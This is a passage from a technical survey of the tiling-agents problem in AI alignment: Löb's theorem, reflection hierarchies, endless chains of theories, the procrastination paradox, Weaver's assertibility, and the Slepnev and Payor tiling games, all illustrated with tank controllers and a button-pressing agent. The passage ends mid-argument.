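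*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that Feferman emphasized that these results do little to help anyone gain knowledge. One can choose presentations along a single path so that uniform reflection eventually proves every arithmetical truth. But no such path has even a Σ<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub> definition, meaning one that begins "there is a set of numbers such that" and then quantifies only over numbers. No agent could therefore compute such a path.

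The number of levels does reflect a theory's strength with the presentations that logicians consider natural, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "natural". *A robust proof-theoretic well-ordering* (2022) describes the lack of a canonical system of notations as the only remaining obstacle to a satisfying answer to the questions it addresses.

An agent should also be able to show that its presentation has no infinite descent. A theory can prove this only for ordinals below its proof-theoretic ordinal. PA can prove it for every ordinal below ε<sub>0</sub>, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, but not for ε<sub>0</sub> itself (Pakhomov and Walsh 2021, *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations*). If builders start an agent at a level too high for its theory to prove well-founded, they have to rely on their own judgement that it is.

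### Endless descending chains of theories

In the cases so far, every line of successors ends because each theory has an ordinal level. Theories in general need not have such levels, so there might be an endless sequence in which each theory proves the next one consistent. The sequence cannot form a closed loop, because the first theory could then combine the consistency proofs into a proof of its own consistency, as Łełyk and Walsh (2025) point out in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*.

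Whether an endless sequence exists depends on what each theory has to prove about the next. "Every batch is eventually finished" is a Π<sub>2</sub> sentence: for every batch there is a time at which it is finished. A Π<sub>3</sub> sentence adds another "for every", as in "after every pump failure there is a time from which the tank always stays cool". A theory is Π<sub>3</sub>-sound if all the Π<sub>3</sub> sentences it proves are true. Π<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub> sentences make claims about every *set* of numbers, and can express that an ordering has no infinite descent. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) settled several cases, which the table lists with older results.

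| What each theory proves about the next | Conditions on the sequence | Is an endless chain possible? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | A program lists the theories, and all of them are sound | Yes | Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay |
| It is consistent | As above, but the theories need only be consistent, and PA proves in one general statement that each proves the next consistent | No | Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay |
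| It is Π<sub>2</sub>-sound | A program lists the theories, and all of them are Π<sub>2</sub>-sound | Yes | Pakhomov and Walsh |
| It is Π<sub>3</sub>-sound | A program lists the theories, and the first is Π<sub>3</sub>-sound | No | Pakhomov and Walsh |
| It is Π<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub>-sound | All the theories are Π<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub>-sound and extend ACA<sub>0</sub>, a theory of numbers and sets | No | Pakhomov and Walsh |
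| Every instance of uniform reflection | A program lists the theories, which are consistent but prove some false "there is" sentences | Yes | Visser, as Łełyk and Walsh report |

The impossibility proof for Π<sub>3</sub>-soundness starts by supposing that a program lists such a chain, beginning with the theories A and B. Let D be the sentence "such a chain exists", and reason in a weak theory of arithmetic with D as an extra axiom.

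1. Without A, the remaining theories still form a chain in which each proves the next Π<sub>3</sub>-sound. This is a true Π<sub>2</sub> sentence, because it says that for every theory in the list there is a proof of a certain kind.
2. A is Π<sub>3</sub>-sound, which is equivalent to being consistent with every true Π<sub>2</sub> sentence. So A is consistent with the sentence in step 1.
3. A proves that B is Π<sub>3</sub>-sound. Together with the sentence in step 1, this implies D, with B as the start of the chain.
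4. D is therefore consistent with the weak theory.

The weak theory with D proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so D is false. The argument does not work for a chain of theories that are only assumed to be consistent, because step 2 fails. A consistent theory may contradict a true Π<sub>2</sub> sentence, including the one expressing that the chain continues.

In a closed system, each agent computes its successor's design, so a program can list the theories of the whole line. The table then shows when such a line can be endless. If every agent must prove its successor's theory Π<sub>3</sub>-sound, no endless line exists. For a Π<sub>1</sub> goal such as keeping the tank cool, consistency is enough, so an endless line remains possible, and Fallenstein's note constructs one that avoids the steady loss of strength.

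Agents that choose their successors' theories in response to outside observations might produce a sequence that no program can list. For Π<sub>3</sub>-soundness, Łełyk and Walsh found that whether a formula can define an endless chain of this kind depends on how it describes the sequence. If the formula directly specifies which sentences are axioms of each theory, a fairly simple formula, of the form Π<sub>1</sub>, can define an endless chain. If the formula instead picks out a program that lists each theory's axioms, and each theory proves that there is a next program, then not even a Σ<sub>2</sub> formula can define one. This excludes every sequence that a computer could produce using a device that decides which programs halt. The second description is closer to what agents do, since they build their successors as programs.

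The result for Π<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub>-soundness also extends to some theories whose axioms no program can list. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) proves a version for theories with Σ<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub> definitions, over a somewhat stronger base theory.

### Alexander's argument about parents and children

In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Samuel Alexander (2020) argues for a similar limit on agents that need not act on proofs. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical kind of system that could attempt any reasonable well-defined task. Under the Knight-Darwin law in biology, no line of organisms can continue forever if each has only one parent. Alexander argues that something similar holds for truthful AGIs, meaning those whose knowledge is all true.

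He measures an agent by the ordinals it can name, using programs as names. The program "End" prints nothing and names 0. A program that prints "End" names 1, and a program that prints names for all the finite numbers names ω. In general, a program is a name if everything it prints is a name, and it names the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals named by its outputs. The definition builds names up from "End", so a program that only prints itself is not a name. An agent's score is the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals named by programs it knows to be names.

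Suppose a truthful parent X builds a truthful child Y, and X knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful. X can write a program P that simulates Y alone in an empty room, instructs it to list names of ordinals forever, and prints whatever it lists. Since X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that P prints only names, and therefore that P is a name too. The ordinal that P names is Y's score, so X's score is higher. Scores fall with each generation, and since ordinals cannot decrease forever, a line of single parents with this knowledge must end.

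X never has to run P, so the argument holds even if Y is far too fast for X to simulate. Y may also be better than X at practical tasks. Picking Y at random from a finite list does not help, because X can know that the result will be truthful only if it knows that every candidate is truthful, and then every candidate has a lower score than X.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the parent *knows* the child to be truthful. An agent that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, and the copy has the same score. Alexander replies that the agent cannot know the copy to be truthful, because of a version of Gödel's theorem for agents that know things. But the parent could even build a child with a higher score than its own, by adding to the copy the claim that the program listing all the names the parent knows is itself a name. If the parent is truthful, this claim is true,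 so the child's knowledge of names is still correct. The parent could not know that the claim is true, but it could still build the child. The theorem therefore limits only the children that a parent knows to be truthful, and does not apply to a parent that is content with strong evidence of truthfulness.

Many handovers also don't require a successor that is truthful about everything. A tank controller may need to know only that its successor's proofs about temperatures are correct. Alexander's theorem does not apply to a parent that knows this much and makes no claims about its child's ordinals. To know that a program is a name, an agent must know that no endless path leads from the program to one of its outputs, then to one of that output's outputs, and so on. This is a Π<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub> claim, and Pakhomov and Walsh also ruled out endless chains for Π<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub>-soundness.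 Alexander notes that the known endless chains of theories exist only for weaker languages, so they do not contradict his theorem.

The other main assumption is that a lone parent knows its child's code. An earlier paper on the same theorem, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), considers the objection that the parent knows the code only at the moment of creation. A child that later reads books or talks to other agents may learn names it could never have found in an empty room.

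This objection is weaker than it looks, because the child can overtake its parent only by relying on information that could have misled it, such as the word of a teacher who happens to be honest. Suppose the parent knows that the child will remain truthful whatever input it receives. The parent can then write a program that goes through all possible finite inputs and prints every name the child would list after any of them. By the same argument as before, the parent's score is higher than any the child could reach by learning.

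Two parents may be able to avoid the limit. In Alexander's example, each writes part of the child's program and keeps that part secret from the other. Neither knows the full code, so the theorem does not apply to either of them, but each can trust the child if it trusts the other parent. It is less clear how the parents would come to trust each other. The theorem's proof uses only what X knows about Y, so it works even if X did not build Y. If each parent knew the other's code and truthfulness, each would have a higher score than the other, which is impossible. At least one must therefore trust the other without knowing its code, perhaps on the word of whoever built them both. If a single agent built both parents and can work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child's score is lower than that agent's.

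The score measures only one ability. Alexander argues that naming ever larger ordinals takes creativity, because any agent that knows a technique can repeat it, so going further requires a new idea. But he grants that an agent could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for the score. The 2019 paper nevertheless used the theorem to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion, in which each system designs a more intelligent one. It concluded only that such an explosion is not certain to happen, and even this depends on treating the score as a measure of intelligence. The theorem puts no fixed limit on the number of generations, and each child may still be faster and more useful than its parent.

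## Endless chains of successors and the danger of endless delay

When agents reason at finite or ordinal levels of reflection, the line of successors has to end, because each agent reasons at a lower level than its builder. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's report gives two constructions that avoid this limit. In the first, the agents use an endless sequence of theories. In the second, they all use one theory that contains an unknown number. Every agent in either line can still use all of PA.

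*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the report, described it as an unreviewed early draft that might contain mathematical errors. Participants at a MIRI workshop in December 2013 then worked on the constructions, and short notes from the workshop settled several open points.

### A sequence of theories with no last member

Controller 0 runs the valve first, controller 1 takes over from it, and so on. Suppose controller n reasons in a theory N(n), which consists of PA and the reflection axioms for N(n+1). Each controller trusts its successor's theory but not its own, so Löb's theorem does not immediately rule out the design.

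The definition looks circular, because N(0) refers to N(1), which refers to N(2), and there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon, in *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*, reports a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein, that exactly one sequence fits a definition of this kind. Unfortunately, every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. To see why, let X be the sentence "every N(n) is inconsistent", and reason in PA:

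1. Suppose PA proves X. Every N(n) contains PA, so every N(n) proves that N(n+1) is inconsistent.
2. Every N(n) also has the axiom "if N(n+1) proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so it proves that N(n+1) is consistent.
3. Every N(n) therefore proves a contradiction, so X is true.

PA has now proved □X → X. By Löb's theorem it proves X, and since PA is sound, X is true.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff block step 2 by attaching a condition to the reflection axioms. Each controller can verify the condition for its own number, but PA cannot prove it for all numbers at once. Their condition involves ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all of mathematics. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". The theory W(n) consists of PA and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

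ψ(n) → for every x: (□<sub>W(n+1)</sub>φ(x) → φ(x)).

If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove any single instance by decoding the number and checking it. But the general statement "for every n, ψ(n)" means that ZFC is consistent. ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, so PA, which is weaker, cannot prove it either.

Suppose controller 5 is considering a handover to controller 6. From the new controller's program, W(5) proves the design fact:

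If H, then for every b: b → □<sub>W(6)</sub>(b → G).

Controller 5 then checks that the number 5 does not encode a contradiction in ZFC. This gives ψ(5), which releases the reflection axiom:

For every b: □<sub>W(6)</sub>(b → G) → (b → G).

The safety claim follows, and so does H → G if the fallback is harmless. Controller 6 can license controller 7 in the same way after checking the number 6, and so on indefinitely. The earlier proof of inconsistency fails because PA cannot show that *every* theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. PA cannot rule out that ψ(n) is false for some n, in which case the extra axioms of W(n) would have no effect.

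### A false belief about set theory

The theories W(n) are consistent if ZFC is, but Fallenstein points out that they are unsound. Each of them proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

This happens because the theories are so close to the inconsistent sequence. Suppose we add to every W(n) the assumption that ψ holds for all numbers. Each enlarged theory can then use its reflection axioms without checking any number. It proves that W(n+1) does not refute the assumption, since anything W(n+1) proves is true, and therefore that the next enlarged theory is consistent. PA proves that this argument works for every n, so the three-step proof applies, and all the enlarged theories are inconsistent. Each original W(n) therefore refutes the assumption, which means it proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC.

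Let m be the smallest such number. If m existed, W(m) would be plain PA, W(m−1) would be PA with one level of reflection, and W(0) would be PA with m levels. A controller that reasons in W(0) therefore concludes that it is at the top of a finite chain of unknown length. It will never find m, because no number it checks will have the required property.

The same observation gives a proof that W(0) is consistent, similar to Fallenstein's proof for a related sequence. ZFC can prove that PA with any finite number of reflection levels is consistent. ZFC can therefore prove that if ZFC is inconsistent, W(0) is consistent, or equivalently that if W(0) is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. Suppose W(0) were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this inconsistency, and therefore its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.

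The false belief does no harm for some goals, such as keeping the tank below 100 °C, which is a Π<sub>1</sub> goal and so needs only a consistent theory. But suppose the goal is to empty the tank eventually, and an engineer connects the drain to a program that searches for contradictions in ZFC and opens the drain if it finds one. W(0) proves that the drain will open, so the controller could approve this arrangement even though the tank would stay full.

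Replacing ψ with a cleverer condition would not make these theories sound. The limit on Π<sub>3</sub>-sound chains, which Łełyk and Walsh also start from, applies to any sequence that a program can list. The reflection axioms in W(n) imply much more about W(n+1) than its Π<sub>3</sub>-soundness, so the sequence can exist only because its theories are not Π<sub>3</sub>-sound.

### A sound sequence of theories

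Building on earlier work by Herreshoff, Yudkowsky and others, Fallenstein and Paul Christiano obtained a sound sequence by making each theory claim less about the next. The theory F(n) consists of PA and a single axiom:

ψ(n) → F(n+1) is consistent.

Each F(n) verifies ψ(n) and proves F(n+1) consistent. The proof that W(0) is consistent also works for F(0), with repeated consistency statements instead of reflection levels. Since every F(n+1) is consistent, the axiom of F(n) is true, so F(n) is sound. The sequence does not violate the limit on chains of consistency proofs, because that limit applies only when PA can prove, as a single general statement, that each theory proves the next one consistent.

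The theories still become weaker at each step. F(n) proves everything that F(n+1) proves, and it also proves that F(n+1) is consistent, which F(n+1) cannot prove itself. But their proof-theoretic ordinals never rise, and ordinals cannot fall forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. By this measure, the loss of strength stops. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the ordinal of PA, but had not checked this.

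The construction also works without set theory. Fallenstein replaces "a contradiction in ZFC" in the condition ψ(n) with "a contradiction in F(0)". If F(0) were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to PA with some finite number of consistency statements added in turn. Anyone who believes that all such theories are consistent can therefore accept the whole sequence.

Trust of this kind covers Π<sub>1</sub> goals, and Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed that it can also cover some comparisons of expected utility. Suppose an agent receives an expected utility between 0 and 1 at each time step. It multiplies each by a weight, and the weights for all future steps add up to a finite total. An action a is at least as good as the fallback if the following holds for every N and M:

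(weighted utility of a up to step N) + (all the weight after step N) ≥ (weighted utility of the fallback up to step M).

The left side is the most that a could still achieve, and the right side is what the fallback has already achieved. If the utilities and weights are computable rational numbers and the total weight is rational, a computer can check the comparison for each pair N and M. The comparison is therefore a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, although it concerns an endless future. An agent using F(n) can trust a successor that proves the comparison in F(n+1).

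### One theory with an unknown constant

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second construction, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent in the line the same theory, T<sub>κ</sub>. This is PA with a new symbol κ, which stands for a natural number that the axioms leave unspecified. For each formula φ, T<sub>κ</sub> has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ−1]),

where □ refers to proofs in T<sub>κ</sub> itself, and φ[κ−1] is φ with κ−1 written in place of κ. If κ is positive, an agent may rely on a proof in its own theory, but it must lower κ by one in the conclusion.

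Löb's theorem does not make T<sub>κ</sub> inconsistent, because T<sub>κ</sub> cannot prove that κ is positive. If φ does not mention κ, the axiom yields only "if κ > 0, then □φ → φ". If φ is 0 = 1, the axiom implies that T<sub>κ</sub> is consistent if κ > 0. If T<sub>κ</sub> could also prove κ > 0, it would prove its own consistency.

We can show by induction that all the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, they are true because each begins with the condition κ > 0, which is false. Now suppose the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything T<sub>κ</sub> proves is also true when κ is n. This is exactly what the axioms mean when κ is n+1, so they are true for n+1 as well.

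To use the theory, the controller needs a criterion that mentions κ. Let S(t, k) mean that the tank stays below 100 °C from second t through second t+k. At second t, a controller takes an action a only if T<sub>κ</sub> proves a → S(t, κ). Since it does not know κ, it must find an argument that works for every value of κ.

Now suppose that the old controller acts at second t, and that the new one would take over at second t+1 with the same criterion and a harmless fallback. The old controller considers two cases:

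- **κ = 0.** It has to prove only that the tank is below 100 °C at second t, which it can do from the current temperature and its axioms about heat.
- **κ > 0.** The new controller adopts a schedule b only if T<sub>κ</sub> proves b → S(t+1, κ). The reflection axiom turns this into b → S(t+1, κ−1), so the tank stays cool from second t+1 through second t+κ. The old controller already knows that it is cool at second t, which completes S(t, κ).

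T<sub>κ</sub> therefore proves H → S(t, κ), and the old controller may hand over. The reflection axiom shortens the guarantee by one second, but the new controller also starts one second later, so the two effects cancel. The new controller can use the same argument for its own successor. An outside observer who knows that the axioms hold for every κ can conclude that the tank stays cool for any number of seconds.

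Using one theory throughout does not entirely prevent a loss of mathematical strength. Fallenstein found that strength still decreases in one formalization of parametric polymorphism. To see how this can happen, suppose the first agent has the extra axiom κ > 5. If a successor that assumes κ > 4 proves a sentence φ about pumps, then T<sub>κ</sub> proves κ > 4 → φ. The reflection axiom changes this to κ−1 > 4 → φ, and the first agent can infer φ because it assumes κ > 5. It could not make this inference for a successor that also assumed κ > 5. The next successor can assume only κ > 3, so later successors lose theorems that depend on a large κ, as they do with finite levels.

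An agent also has no way to observe κ, and it is unclear what believing T<sub>κ</sub> would mean for an agent outside the formal model. The criterion suits goals that divide into time steps, such as keeping a tank cool. For other goals, someone would have to work out where κ could sensibly go.

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related reflection principle in HOL4, a program that helps people construct and check proofs in higher-order logic. They added to HOL4's ordinary logic the assumption that there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. They used this assumption to build a model of the logic within the logic. They then showed how to extend the principle to a method called model polymorphism, for which they assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

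### The button that no agent presses

Trusting a successor can itself lead to failure. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is that someone presses a certain button at any time. At each step the agent can press the button or leave it alone, and if it leaves it alone, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. The agent presses by default and leaves the button alone only if it can prove that someone will press it later.

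An agent that trusts its own later reasoning can argue as follows: "If I leave the button now, then at the next step I will either press it or have proved that someone presses it later. Whatever I prove is true. Either way, someone presses the button, so I can leave it now." The agent leaves the button, faces the same choice at the next step and repeats the argument, so nobody ever presses it. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who keeps putting off work.

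The argument resembles ordinary delegation, in which a manager leaves a job to a reliable colleague, who may pass it on to another. Delegation works if someone eventually does the job. Here, each agent's proof that the button will be pressed later relies on the next agent's proof, and the chain never reaches an agent that presses it.

An agent with a sound theory cannot fail in this way. If it leaves the button unpressed because its theory proves that a later agent will press it, then a later agent does press it. Endless delay therefore means that some agent in the line has proved a false theorem. An agent that adds all its own reflection axioms to its theory has an inconsistent theory, so its failure is not surprising, but agents with consistent theories can fail too.

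Suppose agent n reasons in W(n) and can find any proof that exists. Let P(n) be the sentence "agent n or some later agent presses the button". W(n) proves P(n+1) as follows:

1. Agent n+1 presses the button unless W(n+1) proves P(n+2).
2. If it presses, P(n+1) is true.
3. If W(n+1) proves P(n+2), the reflection axiom in W(n) gives P(n+2), which implies P(n+1).

Agent n therefore doesn't press the button, and neither does any other agent. Every sentence P(n+1) is false, although each agent has a valid proof of its own sentence. Because of their false belief about ZFC, the agents expect the line to reach a number that encodes a contradiction, where the reflection axioms have no effect and an agent has to press the button itself, but no agent has that number if ZFC is consistent.

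The argument does not depend on the particular condition ψ. It shows that if a program can list an endless sequence of theories, each with reflection axioms for the next, at least one of the theories must have false theorems. Fallenstein and Soares also stress that the informal version needs only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, not formal proof. A version of the paradox affects at least one system that uses probabilities.

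### Forms of trust that prevent endless delay

If ZFC is sound, an agent that reasons in ZFC without reflection axioms presses the button at once. It cannot prove that its later self's proofs are true, so it cannot justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The lack of a reflection axiom prevents the agent from accepting a safe improvement, but also from relying on a future press that will never happen.

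*A simple model of the Löbstacle* similarly observes that the strongest ways to restore trust produce inconsistency, while weaker ones can allow endless procrastination. If each agent presses the button when it fails to justify waiting, the constructions described so far behave as follows.

| What the agents use | Does someone press the button? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One theory without reflection axioms | Yes, at once | The agent cannot license a successor because of what the successor will prove in the same theory |
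| One theory with all its own reflection axioms | No | The theory is inconsistent |
| A finite number of reflection levels | Yes, when the levels run out | The line of trusted general reasoners ends |
| The sequence W(n) | No | The theories are consistent but prove false sentences |
| The sequence F(n) | Yes, because the theories are sound | General trust covers only Π<sub>1</sub> conclusions |
| T<sub>κ</sub> | Yes, at once | Trust depends on an unknown number, and the criterion has to allow for it |

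Agents with a finite number of levels may still delay for a long time. A level-3 agent can prove that one of its successors will press the button, so it does not press the button itself. The agents at levels 2 and 1 delay for the same reason. The level-0 agent has no reflection axioms, so it cannot justify another delay and presses the button. A reply to *Relating modal polymorphism to PA with soundness* notes that, in general, a finite descending line of systems cannot produce the paradox. But the controller whose trillion levels last about 32 years could delay the press that long. This would meet a goal that sets no deadline, but it might not be what the person who wanted the button pressed had in mind.

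In T<sub>κ</sub>, the argument for delay fails when κ = 0. The agent can prove that its successor's proof of a later press is correct if κ is positive, but it cannot prove that κ is positive, so it cannot conclude that anyone will press the button. Changing the goal to "someone presses within κ steps" does not justify delay either, because leaving the button unpressed fails this goal when κ = 0.

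A lack of trust can also make an agent overestimate its existing plan, or at least leave it unable to rule out that the plan is excellent. Fallenstein and Soares show this with Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine's later self could find a "proof" for any policy and might happen to adopt the best one. So the machine cannot prove that any change is strictly better than continuing unchanged.

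In *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, agents can continue, quit or explode. They can sometimes use Löb's theorem to establish trust in later agents while keeping a single theory without extra axioms, but this depends on the order in which they consider their options. If an agent has to consider exploding before it has correctly evaluated continuing, its trust in later agents fails. The post concludes that such circular reasoning is probably not a robust basis for trusting successors.

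One could object that the button problem is unrealistic because real tasks have deadlines. A deadline does remove the paradox. Suppose the goal is that someone presses the button by noon, and a computer can check this by running the agents until noon. Then even the theories W(n) cannot prove a false sentence about whether the button is pressed by noon without being inconsistent. The agents may wait until the last second, but then one of them has to press it. Weighting earlier results more heavily, as in Fallenstein and Soares's comparison of utilities, gives the agents a reason to press sooner.

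These changes replace the original goal with one that depends on when things happen. This seems reasonable for a button, but it is harder when nobody knows in advance how long a task should take. A controller told to finish every batch eventually may need to let a difficult batch run past any deadline its builders would have chosen. If it relies on an endless line of successors to finish the batch, their proofs must be sound for more than Π<sub>1</sub> sentences, and neither W(n) nor F(n) guarantees this in general.

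## Replacing full trust in proofs with weaker conditions

The old controller cannot prove that whatever the new one proves is true. It might still prove something weaker, such as that the new controller's conclusions are well justified, or that the new controller will not fail sooner than the old one would. The difficulty is finding a condition that a theory can prove about itself and that is still strong enough to ensure the tank stays cool.

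### Assertible sentences

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver replaces truth with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics this means a proof in the everyday sense of a conclusive argument, not a derivation in some fixed formal system. Write △φ for "φ is assertible". Weaver adds this predicate to a theory that contains PA. His axioms include:

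- **Capture.** φ → △φ. Anyone who has a proof of φ can recognize it as a proof.
- **Distribution.** △(φ → ψ) → (△φ → △ψ).
- **Generality.** If φ(n) is assertible for every number n, then "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible.
- **Jump.** Every other axiom of the theory is assertible.

Weaver leaves out the converse of capture, △φ → φ, which he calls release. Accepting release would mean trusting all justifications at once, including those that use release, and he considers this circular. He also does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

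A self-referring sentence shows why these omissions matter. Let L be equivalent to ¬△L. If L holds, capture gives △L, which contradicts L, so the theory proves ¬L. The argument stops there unless the theory also has release, which would make △L imply L. Then ¬L would imply ¬△L, which is equivalent to L, and the theory would be inconsistent.

The enlarged theory proves, in one general statement, that each of its theorems is assertible:

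□φ → △φ.

The proof goes through a derivation line by line, showing that the axioms are assertible and that each rule preserves assertibility. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because it restricts □φ → φ, and the theory never infers φ from △φ. The new predicate △ also satisfies the derivability conditions, so the theory can prove △φ → φ only where it already proves φ.

Weaver then changes the criterion for action so that if a sentence licenses an action, the assertibility of that sentence also licenses it. In MIRI's 2014 interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, he explains the benefit using the example of a spaceship. The builder writes a program to fill in the details of a long proof that the ship won't blow up, and the program reports success. The builder knows that a proof exists, but cannot conclude that the ship is safe without checking the proof line by line.

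Letting the builder act whenever it knows that a proof of safety exists does not cover every case. Suppose the builder proves that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture, is true, and that a proof of safety exists if the hypothesis is false. The builder then knows that the ship is safe or provably safe, but not which. Both cases imply that it is assertible that the ship is safe, so a builder that requires only assertibility can go ahead.

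The protection this gives depends on the original theory. Weaver proves that if that theory is sound, the enlarged one never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. The agent cannot prove this itself. All the axioms would still hold if every sentence counted as assertible, so the enlarged theory cannot even prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible. It is also not enough for the original theory to be consistent. If the builders start from PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and a controller that used it could adopt any schedule.

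### An assistant that thinks and a successor that acts

Assertibility improves the arrangement where the new controller only searches for proofs and the old one turns the valve. When the new controller reports a proof that schedule b leads to G, the old controller knows □(b → G), infers △(b → G) and may adopt b without reading the proof. Weaver suggests that for a machine that modifies itself, this arrangement could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

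If the new controller turns the valve itself, the old one has to approve all its schedules in advance. Suppose the new controller adopts b only if the theory proves b → △G. The old controller can then show that G is assertibly assertible, △△G, which has one more △ than the new controller's criterion. In the MIRI interview, Weaver gives a finite version in which an agent that accepts nine boxes (△ in the notation here) builds one that accepts eight, and so on. This line of successors eventually ends, like those with a finite number of reflection levels.

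To continue it forever, Weaver adds constants κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub>, κ<sub>3</sub> and so on, each greater by one than the next. Agent i performs an action only if the theory proves that the action leads to G with κ<sub>i</sub> copies of △ in front. When agent 1 considers activating agent 2, it can prove the following:

1. Agent 2 will take some action n, and the theory proves that n leads to G with κ<sub>2</sub> copies of △.
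2. What the theory proves is assertible, so this conditional about n is assertible.
3. By capture, it is also assertible that agent 2 takes action n.
4. So G follows with κ<sub>2</sub> + 1 copies of △, which is κ<sub>1</sub> copies.

This meets agent 1's criterion. All the agents use the same theory, and each can activate the next.

However, no natural numbers satisfy the axioms for the constants, because natural numbers cannot decrease forever. The axioms are still consistent, since any proof uses only finitely many of them and a large enough starting number satisfies those. But it is unclear what κ<sub>1</sub> copies of △ imply about a real tank. Weaver also assumes without proof that his soundness results carry over to this theory.

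The criterion also allows endless delay. If the goal is for someone to press a button, every agent can activate a successor instead of pressing it, because activation counts as an action. Weaver himself was not satisfied with the construction. In the interview, he preferred Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism among the existing approaches and said he felt that something essential was missing from how researchers had posed the problem.

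### Failing no sooner than one's maker

Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) compares the successor with its maker, using a small game. A program X is either offered chocolate or shown the source code of a program Y and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so do all the programs it accepts, all the programs those programs accept, and so on. X can look up whether PA proves any given sentence.

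A program that accepts no successors wins, and so does one that accepts only exact copies of itself, but both rules are very restrictive. A program that accepts Y if PA proves that Y is a winner also wins, but it rejects itself because of the Löbian obstacle. Slepnev therefore considers a program X that accepts Y if PA proves the sentence C, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner".

Under this rule, X accepts every program, even one that refuses chocolate. If PA proves C, then X accepts Y, and since a winner accepts only winners, C is true. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves C, so X accepts Y.

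Slepnev's solution is to count steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. Steps count handovers, not computing time. Call a program n-safe if it cannot lose within n steps. The program X always says yes to chocolate, and accepts Y if PA proves

for every n: if X is n-safe, then Y is n-safe.

The collapse does not recur, because each handover uses up a step. If X is n-safe and accepts Y, it follows only that Y is (n−1)-safe, but the comparison requires Y to be n-safe.

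The proof that X wins is by induction:

1. X is 1-safe because it says yes to chocolate.
2. Suppose X is n-safe, and let Y be any program that X accepts. PA proves that if X is n-safe, then Y is n-safe.
3. PA is sound, so this conditional is true and Y is n-safe.
4. X says yes to chocolate and accepts only n-safe programs, so X is (n+1)-safe.

The argument uses PA's soundness at step 3, every time the induction moves up by one. The person making the argument has to believe that PA is sound, but X doesn't have to, since it only looks for a proof of the comparison. PA cannot prove that X wins, because such a proof would show that PA never proves the comparison for a program that refuses chocolate, and therefore that PA is consistent.

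X accepts itself, since the comparison is then trivial, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. It also accepts rewritten versions of itself. To see why, suppose Y says yes to chocolate and applies the same rule, with itself in place of X. Let D be the comparison that X needs to accept Y. If PA proves D, it can combine D with any comparison that lets Y accept a program Z, so X would accept Z too. X then accepts every program that Y accepts, which makes D true. PA therefore proves □D → D, and by Löb's theorem it proves D.

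A correspondent named Wei suggested a rule without step counting, under which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y accepts chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts. Slepnev found a program that passes the step-counting rule but fails Wei's.

For the tank, we could treat each valve schedule as a program that acts once and has no successor. The old controller could then hand over to a new one that applies the same rule. The old controller would have proved only that the new one is at least as safe as itself, not that the tank will stay cool. This standard is sensible if the builders have good reason to trust the old controller, but the new controller would inherit any false axioms about heat.

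The game also leaves out a main reason for building a successor, which is to find more proofs. The argument for D requires X to accept every program for which a suitable proof exists. A real controller would miss many proofs, so a successor with a better search might accept programs that its maker would have rejected. The argument would then no longer show that the successor is as safe as its maker.

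### Proving that a proof will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor keeps Slepnev's game but changes what a program has to prove about its successor. Under his definition,

X is good if X says yes to chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is good.

The definition of "good" uses the term itself, but only inside a claim about provability, so the diagonal lemma supplies a predicate that satisfies the definition. Payor's program accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y if T proves that Y is good.

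To accept itself, the program needs a proof that it is good. It says yes to chocolate, so what remains is:

For every Y: if T proves that Y is good, then T proves that Y is good.

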